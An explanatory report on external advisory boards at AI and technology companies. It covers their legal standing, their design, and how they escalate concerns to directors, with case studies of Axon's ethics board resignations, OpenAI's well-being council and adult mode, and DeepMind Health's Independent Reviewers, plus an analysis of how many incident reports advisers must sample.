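# External advisory boards for AI companies: access to internal data, independence and escalation to boards of directors

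## What an external advisory board is and whom it advises

An external advisory board is a standing group of outsiders whom a company appoints to advise it. AI companies have set up such boards, also called councils or panels, to advise on safety, ethics and user well-being. The company may ignore the advice unless a charter (the document that sets out the board's powers) provides otherwise. The business school IMD defines an advisory board as a group of outside experts whom an organisation's leadership invites to give non-binding strategic advice. According to IMD, digital and AI ethics boards usually follow this pattern, with the business choosing mostly outside members for their expertise and asking for their views on its plans. The company therefore chooses its advisers and decides when to consult them.

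External advisory boards differ in whom they advise. OpenAI announced one such group in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Its members would advise the company's teams, but OpenAI would remain responsible for the decisions. Other groups advise senior executives, and some proposals would have them advise the board of directors. The choice matters because teams, executives and directors hold very different powers.

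### How authority runs in a company

Shareholders own a company and elect its board of directors, which is legally responsible for the company and appoints the chief executive. The chief executive and the other executives, together called management, run the business day to day. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs Anthropic and many other American companies, puts a company's business under the board's direction. It also lets the holders of a majority of the voting shares remove directors, with exceptions for some share structures.

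A board of directors can delegate a subject such as audit or safety to a committee. In Delaware a committee may exercise nearly all the board's powers, but only directors can belong to it, so an outside expert must become a director to vote on it. At the end of 2025 few AI developers had a board committee for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve developers, credited only three with board-level oversight of risk, and one of those, Anthropic, had no designated risk committee. Anthropic had a safety and risk committee by October 2026. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists two directors on it: the chief executive of Novartis and a former White House official.

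Directors also owe the company fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for its benefit. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith in its best interests. That includes making an honest effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law and that senior managers follow them. The duty of care requires them to make informed decisions. According to Delaware's public guide to the law, directors need not read everything, but they should review what management gives them critically and "not accept it blindly". However, courts enforce this duty only when directors depart drastically from what a careful person in their position would do.

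An external advisory board is outside this structure, and no statute creates it. Kantz's *Considerations in Drafting Board Advisor Arrangements* notes that there is little case law on people who advise directors, so contracts define their position almost entirely. These contracts set out what advisers may see, what they must keep confidential and how long they serve. *The Role of Advisory Boards in Scaling* (2025), by the American law firm Bradley, describes members with no vote, no governing authority and no fiduciary duty, and warns that the law may treat advisers who begin to act like directors as directors. *Corporate Advisory Boards*, by British lawyers at LegalVision, recommends that companies not let advisers vote, approve contracts or attend formal decisions of the directors, because the law may then treat them as "shadow directors", who have a director's duties without having been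 appointed as one.

Many people who write about AI oversight want advisers to be able to communicate directly with the directors, and this ordinary legal caution works against that. A company could allow it and still be cautious, since a written report to a board committee is neither a vote nor an approval. But a company that follows its lawyers' template will probably keep its advisers out of board meetings.

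The Delaware statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company selected with reasonable care, but it does not require them to consult an expert or follow the expert's recommendations. Still, when courts judge whether directors took enough care, they look at what information the directors reviewed and how critically they reviewed it. A warning that reached the directors could therefore count in a later court case, while one left with a product team probably would not.

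Advisers may need to persuade someone other than the directors about a decision such as releasing a new model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that in most of the twelve companies the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in November that Anthropic's prospectus, the document it published for its sale of shares, did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Advisers who report to management may have access to whoever decides. If they report to the directors instead, they have access to people who can overrule or replace that person but may hear of the matter late.

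### Five kinds of body

Advisory boards are easy to confuse with other bodies that review a company's conduct. The table shows the usual arrangement for each, though charters and contracts vary.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it sees | Can it bind the company? | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External advisory board | The company, often management | What the company chooses to share | No, unless its charter says so | Management, sometimes the directors |
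| Oversight body with binding powers | The company at first, sometimes through a trust; later often the body itself | Material on the cases within its remit | Yes, within that remit | The company and the public |
| Board committee | The board of directors, from among its own members | Company records and staff, largely through management | Yes, as far as the directors delegate power to it | The board of directors |
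| Contracted evaluator | The company, by contract | The models, documents and staff that the contract covers | No | The company; the public where the contract allows |
| Statutory auditor | Shareholders or the directors' audit committee, under rules set by law | Accounting records and explanations, as a legal right | No, but it can withhold a clean opinion on the accounts | Shareholders and the audit committee |

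A single body can both advise a company and make decisions that bind it. Meta's Oversight Board does both when it reviews the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of its members, reports more than 200 decisions that bound Meta to leave content up or take it down. It also reports more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta adopted roughly 75 percent in whole or in part, by the board's own count.

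A legal right to information can also give an outsider influence, even without the power to bind the company. A statutory auditor, the accounting firm that the law requires many companies to engage, cannot give management orders, but it has a right to see the books whether or not management agrees. A contracted evaluator has only the access that the company agreed to. This category includes embedded evaluators, outside organisations whose staff work inside an AI company to assess its models and safety practices, though they have much wider access than most.

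Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust fits none of the five rows. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who hold a special class of shares. Stokel-Walker reported that, as of 19 November 2026, those shares let the trust appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Advisory boards have no such power. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, so it influences the company through the directors it chooses.

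### Five design questions

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sorts a company's choices into five areas: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. It defines an ethics board as any collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, so its options include groups of employees as well as outsiders. The preprint dates from April 2023, two and a half years before OpenAI announced its Expert Council, and draws on a handful of cases and general reasoning about corporate governance. Nobody had measured which designs reduce harm at the time, so the advantages and disadvantages described below are arguments rather than empirical findings.

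The paper lists six possible responsibilities for the advisory body. One is to advise the directors on research priorities, commercial strategy, partnerships and fundraising. Many directors work part-time and depend on management for information, so an independent ally could help them. But if the directors care mainly about profit or prestige, the advisers usually cannot make them act. Another is to oversee releases of models and publications, which the paper describes as one of the most important points at which to intervene. A third is to support individual risk assessments, such as by flagging missing hazards or commissioning an outside audit. This adds another check, but other teams may assess risks less thoroughly because they count on the advisers to catch mistakes.

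A fourth option is for the body to review the company's risk management as a whole. Schuett and colleagues expect this to add a good deal at a company without internal auditors but little at one that already has them. Most members will lack the specialist expertise, however, and part-time members will lack the time. The body could also interpret the company's ethical principles, which is much more useful if those principles influence the company's decisions than if they exist for publicity. Finally, it could receive reports from whistleblowers, which Schuett and colleagues call very promising, though they add that it "could easily make things worse".

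Their second question is about legal structure, which involves a trade-off between independence and knowledge of the company. They define an external body as a separate legal entity, or a group of individuals who work under contract with such an entity or with the company. Such a body can hold the company to a contract and is less subject to internal incentives. It might also serve several companies and build up expertise that way. But the authors expect few companies to accept such a strong commitment, and they expect outsiders to take longer to get information and understand how the company works. A group of employees gets information more easily, but management can disband it at will, and its members have less protection if they press for unwelcome measures. An external body could partly make up for its limited knowledge by sending members as liaisons to research meetings or meetings of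 the board of directors, where they would learn more about the company and get to know its staff.

The directors or a formation committee can choose an advisory board's initial members. The paper often favors a committee because a bad first choice may end the project, as happened with Google's council in 2019. It recommends that the advisory board choose later members itself, since the company could otherwise change the board's direction over time. Removing a member should require a special majority and a special reason, which should never be the substance of the member's decisions. Senior members may find it easier to get information and influence executives, but they are harder to recruit, and junior people often do the actual work. Full-time members could examine complex cases properly, but none of the external bodies the paper covers seemed to require full-time service.

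An advisory board will tend towards inaction if the required majority or the quorum (the number of members who must take part for a vote to count) is too high. If only the company can call a special meeting, members cannot respond to an emergency on their own initiative. A contract can make the board's decisions binding, perhaps with a right for the company's directors to override them by the same majority. The authors think binding powers would make a board more effective and more credible, and that many companies would refuse them for that reason. Even with binding powers, the board cannot force the company to comply, and the worst legal consequence of a breach is liability under the contract. Without them, members can still publish their view or resign, and employees or shareholders can apply pressure.

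An advisory board's main resources are money, information and outside expertise. Direct funding gives the company leverage over the advisory board, and funding it through a trust that receives several years' money in advance reduces that leverage. The company may also withhold or overemphasise facts, deliver them late or hide the important part in a long document. Members can gather information themselves by requesting documents or talking to trusted employees, but this takes time, and they may be unable to get some papers, such as minutes of the directors' meetings. Hiring outside experts helps members who lack time or specialist knowledge, though it may only duplicate an audit the company has already commissioned.

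Schuett and colleagues argue that other parts of a company could perform every function of an ethics board, and that the board's value lies in being an extra safety net when the stakes are high. That seems right for a board that only gives opinions, but it understates the value of one that can also publish them, because internal auditors and risk officers normally cannot publish theirs.

### From mandate to escalation

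Outside advice must pass through several stages before it can change a decision, and it can be lost at any of them. The advisory board first needs a mandate, a written statement of what it may review, when the company must consult it and what it may do. The board then receives information, deliberates and gives its advice, and the company responds. If the response does not resolve a concern, the board escalates it, which means taking it to a higher level of authority.

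If an advisory board has a narrow mandate, a question may never reach it. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. Even when a question does reach the advisers, they may have too little information to see the problem, or may not meet before the company decides. Google planned four meetings a year for its 2019 council, and a company can easily decide on a release and carry it out between two quarterly meetings. Such failures leave little trace, and the share of recommendations a company adopts, such as the 75 percent at Meta, covers only the recommendations a board made.

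A written recommendation to a named executive leaves a record that a director could later read, unlike a remark in a conversation with a product team. The executive may accept the recommendation, reject it or not answer. A duty to respond rules out not answering by requiring the executive to accept the advice or give written reasons for rejecting it. Yoshino and Lemos would go further and have companies respond publicly to both binding decisions and recommendations.

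Even when management has a duty to respond to the advisers, it can still reject their advice. If it rejects a serious warning, the advisers need a way to take it to the board of directors. The contract or charter has to provide one, because company law gives advisers no seat on that board and no right to be heard by it. Without such a route, members can still go public, though a confidentiality clause may prevent this. They can also resign, but they then lose any access they had.

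## Who sets the agenda and what companies do with the advice

In June 2022 the taser maker Axon announced that it would develop taser drones to stop school shootings, a use that its ethics advisers had never reviewed. The advisers could not control which proposals came before them. In January 2026 OpenAI reportedly told its well-being advisers that it would go ahead with a feature they had already objected to. They had no right to a reasoned answer. Both companies later put the product on hold, but the evidence that the advisers led to these decisions is weak, especially at OpenAI.

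### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon created its AI Ethics Board about four years before the dispute. Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, chaired it. The members were specialists in AI, privacy, law enforcement, civil liberties and public policy, and they all understood that they could only advise.

The board had some success. In 2019 Axon announced that it would not put facial recognition on its body cameras, and The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* traces that decision to the board's work. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), signed by nine members, lists other results. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, promoted legislation on licence-plate readers and set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. Members also learned which products Axon was considering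 and could warn the public and legislators about them. The signatories were describing their own influence, but they were also denouncing the company and had no reason to flatter it.

Axon first mentioned an armed drone to the board more than a year before the resignations, according to *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), a press release from the Policing Project, the university centre that Friedman founded. Police would use the drone to disarm someone from a distance when an officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board worried that police would misuse the drone, that it would lead them to use force more often, and that the harm would fall mostly on communities of colour and others that were already overpoliced. A few weeks before the resignations, the board voted 8–4 to recommend against even a limited pilot. Axon was free to run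 the pilot anyway, so the members also specified the controls a pilot would need. They had also started writing a public report.

Up to this point the process had worked about as well as an advisory process can. The board had a specific proposal, had plenty of time to review it, and took a recorded vote.

In late May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company had begun developing taser drones to stop mass shootings. *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes Smith's concept video, in which drones sit in school ceilings in cases that look like smoke detectors. When a teacher presses a panic button, a trained pilot flies one at the attacker by remote control. The plan also called for live-streaming surveillance cameras,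 although the advisory board had warned Axon for years against persistent real-time surveillance.

Friedman told The Markup he had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required". Nine members resigned on 6 June. By then Smith had announced a pause in the Taser drone plans. He said he had meant to "initiate a conversation", and called it unfortunate that some members had left before Axon could address their technical questions. In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Friedman asked what the emergency was, since on its own best timeline Axon would have nothing ready for a couple of years.

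Published counts of the board's size range from 11 to 13. The Policing Project's press release gives 13, while The Markup and Barrett give 12. Twelve people voted on the pilot, so 11 is too low unless someone left in the few weeks before the resignations. A thirteenth member may have abstained or missed the vote. Nine members resigned, a majority on any of these counts. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of those who resigned had supported it or not voted. Some of the anger was therefore probably about the school plan and the way Axon launched it, rather than about taser drones in general.

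### Changes of use and the duty to consult

An ethics review covers a product in a particular use, and its findings depend on who operates the device, where, what triggers it and what data it needs. Axon's board had considered police officers using a taser on someone they might otherwise shoot, so it could weigh the harm from the taser against the harm from a bullet. A drone installed next to a camera in a classroom ceiling would spend nearly all its time above children who posed no threat.

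In a January 2023 report, the former members set out what a review of the school plan would have covered. According to The Markup, they pointed out that gunshot sounds would activate the surveillance system, which raised questions of accuracy and privacy. They also expected more surveillance to lead to more punishment for minor offences, with Black students worst affected because they are four times as likely to attend a heavily surveilled school. The earlier proposal was for police use only and did not raise these questions about schools. Axon could truthfully have said that its ethics board had spent over a year on the taser drone, but parents would have learned almost nothing about the school plan from that.

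Companies can guard against this with a mandatory consultation trigger, a rule listing the events that require the company to consult its advisers before proceeding. The resigning members said Axon had made such a commitment, but its exact terms are hard to check. By September 2023, the web page that had held the board's governing principles led instead to Smith's letter about the pause.

The Axon case suggests that such a rule should cover new uses as well as new products, and should define a new use as one that involves a different group of users, a different setting, a new source of data, or a larger role for automation. The rule should also apply before a public announcement. A rule that applied only before a sale would have made no difference in June 2022, because Axon had nothing to sell, and its annual report for 2022–23 confirmed that it had not shipped any taser drones. Once a chief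 executive has publicly promised a product, dropping it is somewhat embarrassing for the company, and advisers find it harder to argue against.

Someone other than the product's main supporter should decide whether the rule applies. At Axon that supporter was Smith, the chief executive, who had promoted drones in schools since at least 2019, when he described them in a book. He argued that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. That is a fair reason to publish a proposal, but it doesn't explain why he couldn't consult the board first, especially since the board was already preparing a public report.

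Under a broad rule, a company will lose time waiting for advisers, who have other jobs and cannot review every change to every product. Axon dealt with this by limiting what its advisers review. In September 2022 it introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". Axon calls the council independent, though an Axon executive vice president leads it. The Markup found no public reports from the council and no copy of its operating principles, so outsiders could not tell who chose the products or whether a change of use would prompt another review.

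### OpenAI's Expert Council and adult mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, it had eight members, from fields such as psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. By June 2026 OpenAI's page about the council listed six. Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford were missing, without explanation, and their absence may have nothing to do with the dispute over erotic content.

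OpenAI had already asked individual council members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that their teenager seemed to be in distress, and it credits them with shaping the tone of those messages. It promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how AI should behave in sensitive situations, but it did not promise to consult the council before changing what ChatGPT is allowed to do.

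Such a change came within hours, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults, a feature that became known as adult mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says the post surprised OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI had banned erotic content since late 2021. Lifting the ban was a change of use like Axon's, since people would be using the same chatbot for something previously prohibited.

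Altman defended the decision on grounds of personal freedom, saying that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). He compared the policy to film ratings, which protect children and leave adults to choose, and said OpenAI would still respond appropriately to users in a mental-health crisis.

The only account of what happened next inside the council comes from the *Journal*, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Hindustan Times also ran the March 2026 article, under the title *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Members had already expressed strong reservations when OpenAI's representatives met them in January for what the article calls an update. They learned that the company was going ahead regardless, and were furious and unanimous in their objections. They warned that erotica could make users emotionally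 dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

The Decoder calls this a unanimous vote, but the *Journal* describes people voicing objections at the meeting. The difference matters because a vote would have left a formal recommendation like the one at Axon. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* is also based on the *Journal*'s article, so the extra coverage doesn't independently confirm the story.

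The *Journal* also reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system, which was supposed to keep minors out, was at one point classifying about 12 percent of them as adults. ChatGPT has roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million would have passed as adults, though many would never have looked for erotica. OpenAI replied that its system performs about as well as others in the industry and that none will ever be completely foolproof. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, some adults also complained that ChatGPT had taken them for teenagers. Making the system stricter would normally let in fewer minors but shut out more adults, so someone has to choose which error to accept. A council with experts on child development could reasonably expect a say in that choice.

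OpenAI's spokeswoman also told the *Journal* that the feature would produce only text, which she described as smut rather than pornography. She said OpenAI trains its models not to encourage exclusive relationships with users and planned to monitor the long-term effects. These points at least partly address the council's worries, but she made them to a newspaper, after the council had heard that the decision stood. A duty to respond would have required OpenAI to give the council written reasons, including how many misclassified minors it considered acceptable.

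OpenAI might have had good reasons to overrule the council. Specialists in mental health and child development naturally focus on harms in their own fields, and they have no special authority on how much freedom adults should have. Some OpenAI employees worried that blocking erotica relied on the same logic as older bans on taboo subjects, such as LGBT content.

The feature did not appear. OpenAI first planned to launch it in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026, and in early March postponed it again. On 26 March, Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. On 6 September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it still had no launch date and that the old restrictions applied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces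 new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, a mid-November account of OpenAI's content changes over the previous year, does not mention adult mode. This is consistent with a continuing hold but doesn't prove it.

### Did the advice cause the delay?

The council objected in January and the feature stalled in March. However, OpenAI had heard the objections before the January meeting and decided to go ahead anyway, so something must have changed between January and March. There are several possible explanations, and more than one may be right.

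| Explanation for the hold | Where it comes from | What records would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Other work mattered to more users | OpenAI's statement, in Tom’s Guide | Plans that moved staff to other projects for reasons unrelated to safety |
| Technical problems, including the age errors and models that OpenAI had trained to refuse sexual content | The *Journal*, in the Hindustan Times, and the *Financial Times*, in Android Authority | A launch test that the feature failed, with release planned for when it passed |
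| Objections from staff | The same two newspapers | Internal memos that the decision-makers cited |
| Investors saw large risks and little profit | The *Financial Times*, in Android Authority | Letters from investors, or minutes of directors' meetings |
| The council's advice | An inference from the order of events | A decision paper that cites the council, or new conditions that match its warnings |

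OpenAI's explanation is quite plausible. Thubron notes in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that the company had closed its video app Sora less than a week before it confirmed the indefinite hold, as part of a turn towards business products and away from what it called "side quests". Adult mode looks like another side quest. Investors also had a recent reason to be wary, because xAI, a competitor, had faced bans in some regions after users of its Grok chatbot made undressed images of real people, including minors.

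Staff opposition is also a strong candidate, because it had worked before. In 2024, before the council existed, a group of employees and executives suggested a range of pornographic products. Colleagues objected that OpenAI was already struggling to protect users' mental health, and the idea went no further. In the dispute over adult mode, several employees raised concerns much like the council's. One was Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, according to a February 2026 *Journal* article that also ran in Mint as *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*. OpenAI dismissed her in early January. It told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and said publicly that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

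The best evidence of the council's influence is OpenAI's reported plan to use the hold to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision. Emotional dependence was one of the council's main worries, but employees had listed the same risk in internal documents. The council may have strengthened their position by agreeing with them. It may also have influenced OpenAI through press coverage after its private advice had failed. The *Journal* reported the council's opposition in February, before the March postponement, and investors could read about it there.

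A list of accepted recommendations can include changes that advice alone did not bring about. According to a press account on the MIT Media Lab's website, safety researchers at OpenAI had earlier suggested that ChatGPT nudge people to take a break during very long sessions. The idea came out of a study of heavy users that OpenAI had done with the lab. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the suggestion lapsed. The company returned to it months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

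To measure its advisers' influence, a company would need to write down its plans before they speak, then record what it decided and why. OpenAI came close to doing the first part by accident when it told the council in January that it was going ahead. Comparing many products would help more, because it could show whether features that advisers oppose change more often than similar features they accept. An adoption rate such as Meta's 75 percent cannot show how much influence advisers had, since the company may have intended some of those changes anyway. A company with a duty to respond to advice would routinely put its reasons in writing. British nuclear licences go further and legally require licensees to report rejected advice.

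### Resignation as a sanction

The resignations at Axon are more likely to have made a difference. Smith had told the Associated Press the previous week that he was pressing ahead with the project, but within days he paused it in a statement that referred to the departing members. No change in business strategy explains the pause. Public criticism could also have contributed, and Smith himself credited the discussion that followed his announcement.

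The resignations seem to have done Axon only modest harm. It got some bad publicity and lost advisers it had worked with for four years. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, submitted a proposal to stop the drone programme and complained that the company had not sought meaningful input from its ethics board before the announcement. But in April 2023 Axon was again describing armed robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone manufacturer. That September a spokesman told The Markup that Axon was still exploring a taser drone but had no product for sale. The company expected revenue of more than $1.5 billion for the year. The school drones might have been much further along without the resignations, but there is no way to check.

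By leaving, the members lost their knowledge of Axon's plans, which they had valued partly because it let them warn legislators early. They also lost any chance to hold the company to the controls they had drawn up for a pilot. They could still publish, and their January 2023 report called for safety and accuracy thresholds, approval by local lawmakers and a human decision before any drone used force. But by then they were outside critics, and Axon had a new council that had made none of these demands in public. The Markup could not establish whether the company was still consulting ethics experts about the drone.

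Resignation is also poorly suited to everyday disagreements, because a member can use it only once. Axon's advisers had stayed when the company rejected their advice before. When they did act, they pleaded with Smith in private, criticised the plan in public and then resigned, all within about a week. The threat of leaving probably influences a company more than the departure itself, provided the company believes the threat and cares about the embarrassment. Resigning together also helped draw attention, since nine resignations on one day made national news and a single one might not have. But only three or four members remained, and a company that wants a more agreeable panel can build one around those who stay.

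As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's council took a different course. The *Journal* described its members as furious, but the coverage of the dispute mentions no joint resignation. People who knew what the members had said, possibly employees rather than members, talked to the newspaper. Either way, the leak made the objections public while the advisers kept their seats, which resignation could not have done. But a company that reads its advisers' private objections in a newspaper has a reason to tell them less next time.

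## What part-time advisers can see

OpenAI's Expert Council warned that minors would find a way into adult mode. The strongest evidence for that warning was the age-prediction system's 12 percent error rate for minors, which the press reported in March 2026. If OpenAI had not already given the council that figure, the advisers made their argument without it.

AI companies hold a great deal of information, from published policies to raw records of conversations. An advisory board that meets a few times a year can use some of it immediately, but would need specialist help, or far more time than its members have, to use the rest.

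### Layers of internal information

| Layer | Question it answers | Can a group that meets a few times a year use it? | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents, such as safety policies and reports on new models | What does the company tell the public? | Yes | None, though the company may have left passages out for the reasons below |
| Management briefings | What does management plan, and what does it consider risky? | Yes, since management prepares them for the advisers | Trade secrets, securities law |
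| Evaluation results | How did a model behave in tests? | Summaries, yes, but a specialist has to judge the tests | Security, trade secrets |
| Incident records | What has gone wrong in practice? | A sample of them | Users' privacy, security, legal privilege |
| Training and deployment logs | What exactly did the system do, and when? | Rarely, without technical staff and search tools | Users' privacy, trade secrets |
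| Staff interviews | What worries the people who do the work? | Yes, a few at each visit | Trade secrets, legal privilege |
| Legal advice | What does the company think the law requires, and where might it be liable? | Yes, if a member knows enough law to follow it | Legal privilege |

The layers of information that are easiest to use are also the least likely to contain a surprise. A briefing covers the questions management already has in mind, so advisers who see nothing else can only comment on management's view of the problem. Logs, by contrast, may contain the answer to almost any question about what a system did, but nobody can read millions of conversations between meetings. Searching them is a job for full-time analysts or outside evaluators such as METR.

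Evaluation results and incident records are probably the best use of a part-time adviser's attention. An error rate of 12 percent is quick to present, and a psychologist can see why it matters without understanding the software, though she would need help to find out whether the test users resembled real teenagers. Advisers can also learn from an hour's interview with an engineer which documents exist and which ones to ask for, but the engineer may be less frank when a manager is in the room.

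### Why companies withhold information

In the United States and Britain, the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that shows its training methods to outsiders who have not agreed to keep them confidential could therefore weaken its legal position. Sharing a detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards also creates a security risk, because others could use it to do the same.

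Privacy restricts access to incident records and logs, which may contain what users told a chatbot about their health or their marriage. Removing names helps, though people often identify themselves in what they write. Legal privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. A company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders may lose that protection, and someone suing it could then obtain the advice.

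Securities law adds another restriction once a company's shares are listed. Advisers who learn something that could move the share price must not trade on it or pass it on. American rules also limit what a listed company may tell shareholders and market professionals before it tells the public, unless they have agreed to keep the information confidential. A listed company will therefore almost always want its advisers to sign a confidentiality agreement before it tells them about an unreleased model.

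These reasons are often genuine, but a company with something to hide can also use them as excuses, and an adviser who hears only "we can't share that" can't tell which is happening. Most of the reasons justify taking precautions rather than refusing access. Advisers can read sensitive papers on the company's premises, staff can remove names from incident reports, and advisers who can't see the company's legal advice can commission their own.

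### How many incident reports to read

Suppose a company has N incident reports, of which m are serious, and its advisers read k of them at random. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(N, k) possible samples, and C(N − m, k) of them contain no serious report. The chance of seeing at least one serious report is therefore:

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

With 400 reports, four of them serious, the formula gives these results:

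| Reports read | Chance of seeing at least one serious report |
|---|---|
| 20 | 19% |
| 80 | 59% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 211 | 95% |

Advisers who read 20 new reports at each of four quarterly meetings would read 80 in a year and still have a 41 percent chance of missing all four serious cases. Even if they found one, it might not be until the last quarter. To be 95 percent sure of seeing one, they would have to read more than half the file. Reading a hundred reports at 15 minutes each would take one person 25 hours. These figures overstate the chance of finding a serious case, because they assume that whoever reads a serious report will recognise it as serious.

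Management could do much better than chance by handing over the 20 reports it ranked as most serious. If the ranking was right, the advisers would see all four. But if management chose 20 typical cases, or 20 that showed how well the company responds, the advisers might see none of the four. This can happen without bad faith, because staff naturally choose closed cases, which have complete files and a clear lesson, while the worst incidents may still be under investigation or with the lawyers. An incident that nobody yet understands may also have a low severity rating.

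Advisers also learn almost nothing from finding no serious reports in a selection made by management. If the file held 11 serious reports, a random sample of a hundred would miss all of them only about 4 percent of the time, so advisers who found none in such a sample could be fairly confident that the file held no more than ten. They could not draw that conclusion if management had chosen the hundred.

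Advisers with a right to draw their own sample can combine the two methods. They read every case the company rates as serious, then test the ratings by reading a random sample of the rest. Suppose the company has rated only two of the four serious cases correctly. Advisers who read those two and 98 of the other 398 would have about a 43 percent chance of finding at least one of the two underrated cases. Finding one would be evidence of a fault in the rating system, which matters more than one missed case.

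To draw a random sample of incident reports, the advisers need a complete, numbered list. The company must not be able to swap an awkward report for another, and the advisers should be able to tell if it withholds one they drew. A random sample can't reveal incidents that nobody wrote down. Interviews with staff are a better way to find those.

### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014, gave unusually wide access to a panel of nine unpaid, part-time outsiders called Independent Reviewers. It announced the panel in February 2016, when it launched its DeepMind Health division. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. In October and November 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for testing the app.

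In its first annual report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described its access as "almost unfettered". It read the company's unredacted hospital contracts and letters between the company, the hospital and two regulators. Members questioned the Streams team about how hospitals would use the app, and security analysts hired by the panel went into the data centre. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament and the panel's first chair, writes in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that the only thing closed to the panel was confidential patient data.

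The reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press whenever they liked. They set their own agenda, had their own secretariat, and had to produce only a public annual report, over which DeepMind had no say. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year to spend without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and the company covered the difference. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, the executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies that handle sensitive data to do the same.

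#### What the reviewers commissioned and found

The reviewers spent much of their money on expertise they lacked. They admitted that they couldn't judge the security of DeepMind's systems themselves, so they asked three firms for quotations and chose First Base Technologies. Its analysts spent two weeks examining the app, the connections between systems, the servers and the data centre. They found eleven weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published their reports in full. Huppert later asked Microsoft's health division whether it would allow a similar audit. By his account, the division said it didn't need one because it knew its product was secure.

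The panel sought legal advice from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve. It asked him whether DeepMind had controlled the patient data or only processed it on behalf of the Royal Free hospital, whether DeepMind had broken data-protection law or breached confidence, and whether the redactions in its published contracts were appropriate. He concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data, and he found no evidence of a breach of confidence. On that reading, the hospital was responsible for any failure to protect the data. In the week the panel's report came out, the Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act.

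The panel also hired Hu-Tech, a firm that studies how people use equipment. The firm noticed that clinicians couldn't operate the app's screen in surgical gloves, and that an alert button labelled "Will you see this person" could confuse them. Specialists recommended by Britain's medical royal colleges reviewed the clinical value of three projects, and another expert reviewed how DeepMind involved patients. The panel's own concerns included the vague wording of the first data agreement and DeepMind's failure to reassure the public about its links with Google.

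DeepMind replied to the recommendations one by one in DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017). It promised to publish all future contracts with the health service and to fix all the security weaknesses, though it argued that the one rated medium posed no material risk. A year later the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) found that DeepMind had dealt with the security findings, replaced the confusing button and added a warning for lost signal. DeepMind had also published one more hospital contract, with a trust in Yeovil. The reviewers thought its work with patients and the public had changed the most.

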